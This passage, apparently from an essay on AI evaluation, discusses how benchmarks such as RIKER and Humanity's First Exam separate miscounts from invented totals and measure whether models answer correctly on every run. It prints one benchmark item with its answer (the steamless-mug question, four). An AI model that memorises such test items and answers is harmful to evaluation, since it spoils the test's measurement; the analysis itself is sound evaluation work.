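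Scoring wrong counts separately from fabrications is sensible, since including every miscount would make the fabrication rate harder to interpret. But it assumes that none of the wrong counts were invented, and the test can't establish that. Qwen3 Coder 480B got 93.1% of the multi-document questions right at 32,000 tokens and 60.7% at 200,000. These scores don't show how many of the additional errors were miscounts and how many were made-up numbers. The questions about absent facts don't show this either, because a model might admit that a landlord doesn't exist and still make up a total when a real landlord has too many leases to count.

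RIKER's database could fill this gap if the test asked models to list the items they counted. Suppose a landlord has seven leases and the model answers nine. If the two extra leases belong to other landlords, the model has miscounted. If they appear in no document, the model has invented them. If the model lists only seven but answers nine, the total doesn't come from its own list. Software could sort most answers this way without a human or model grader.

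### Being right every time

Roig ran each test eight times and averaged the results. Averages are suitable for comparing models, but someone who relies on a total needs to know whether the model gets it right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in front in a picture have no steam rising from them (the answer is four).

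The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right on every try at every variant in a group, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could do these tasks, but not reliably.

Some of this fall is unavoidable. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also designed the questions to make models fail, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The scores are therefore not error rates for ordinary questions. They are also a poor guide to how often models get totals wrong in text, because mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

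This method catches errors that a model repeats consistently, such as wrongly answering "five mugs" every time, which asking again without an answer key would miss. But it scores only final answers, so it can't distinguish a miscount from a guess.

The four figures could use the same stricter standard. The tester would ask each question several times, in several wordings, and report the share of questions for which every input was grounded every time. The stricter standard matters most for routine work. If a model's total is grounded in 97% of runs and a company uses it in a monthly report, there is a 31% chance that at least one of the year's twelve reports will contain an invented total.
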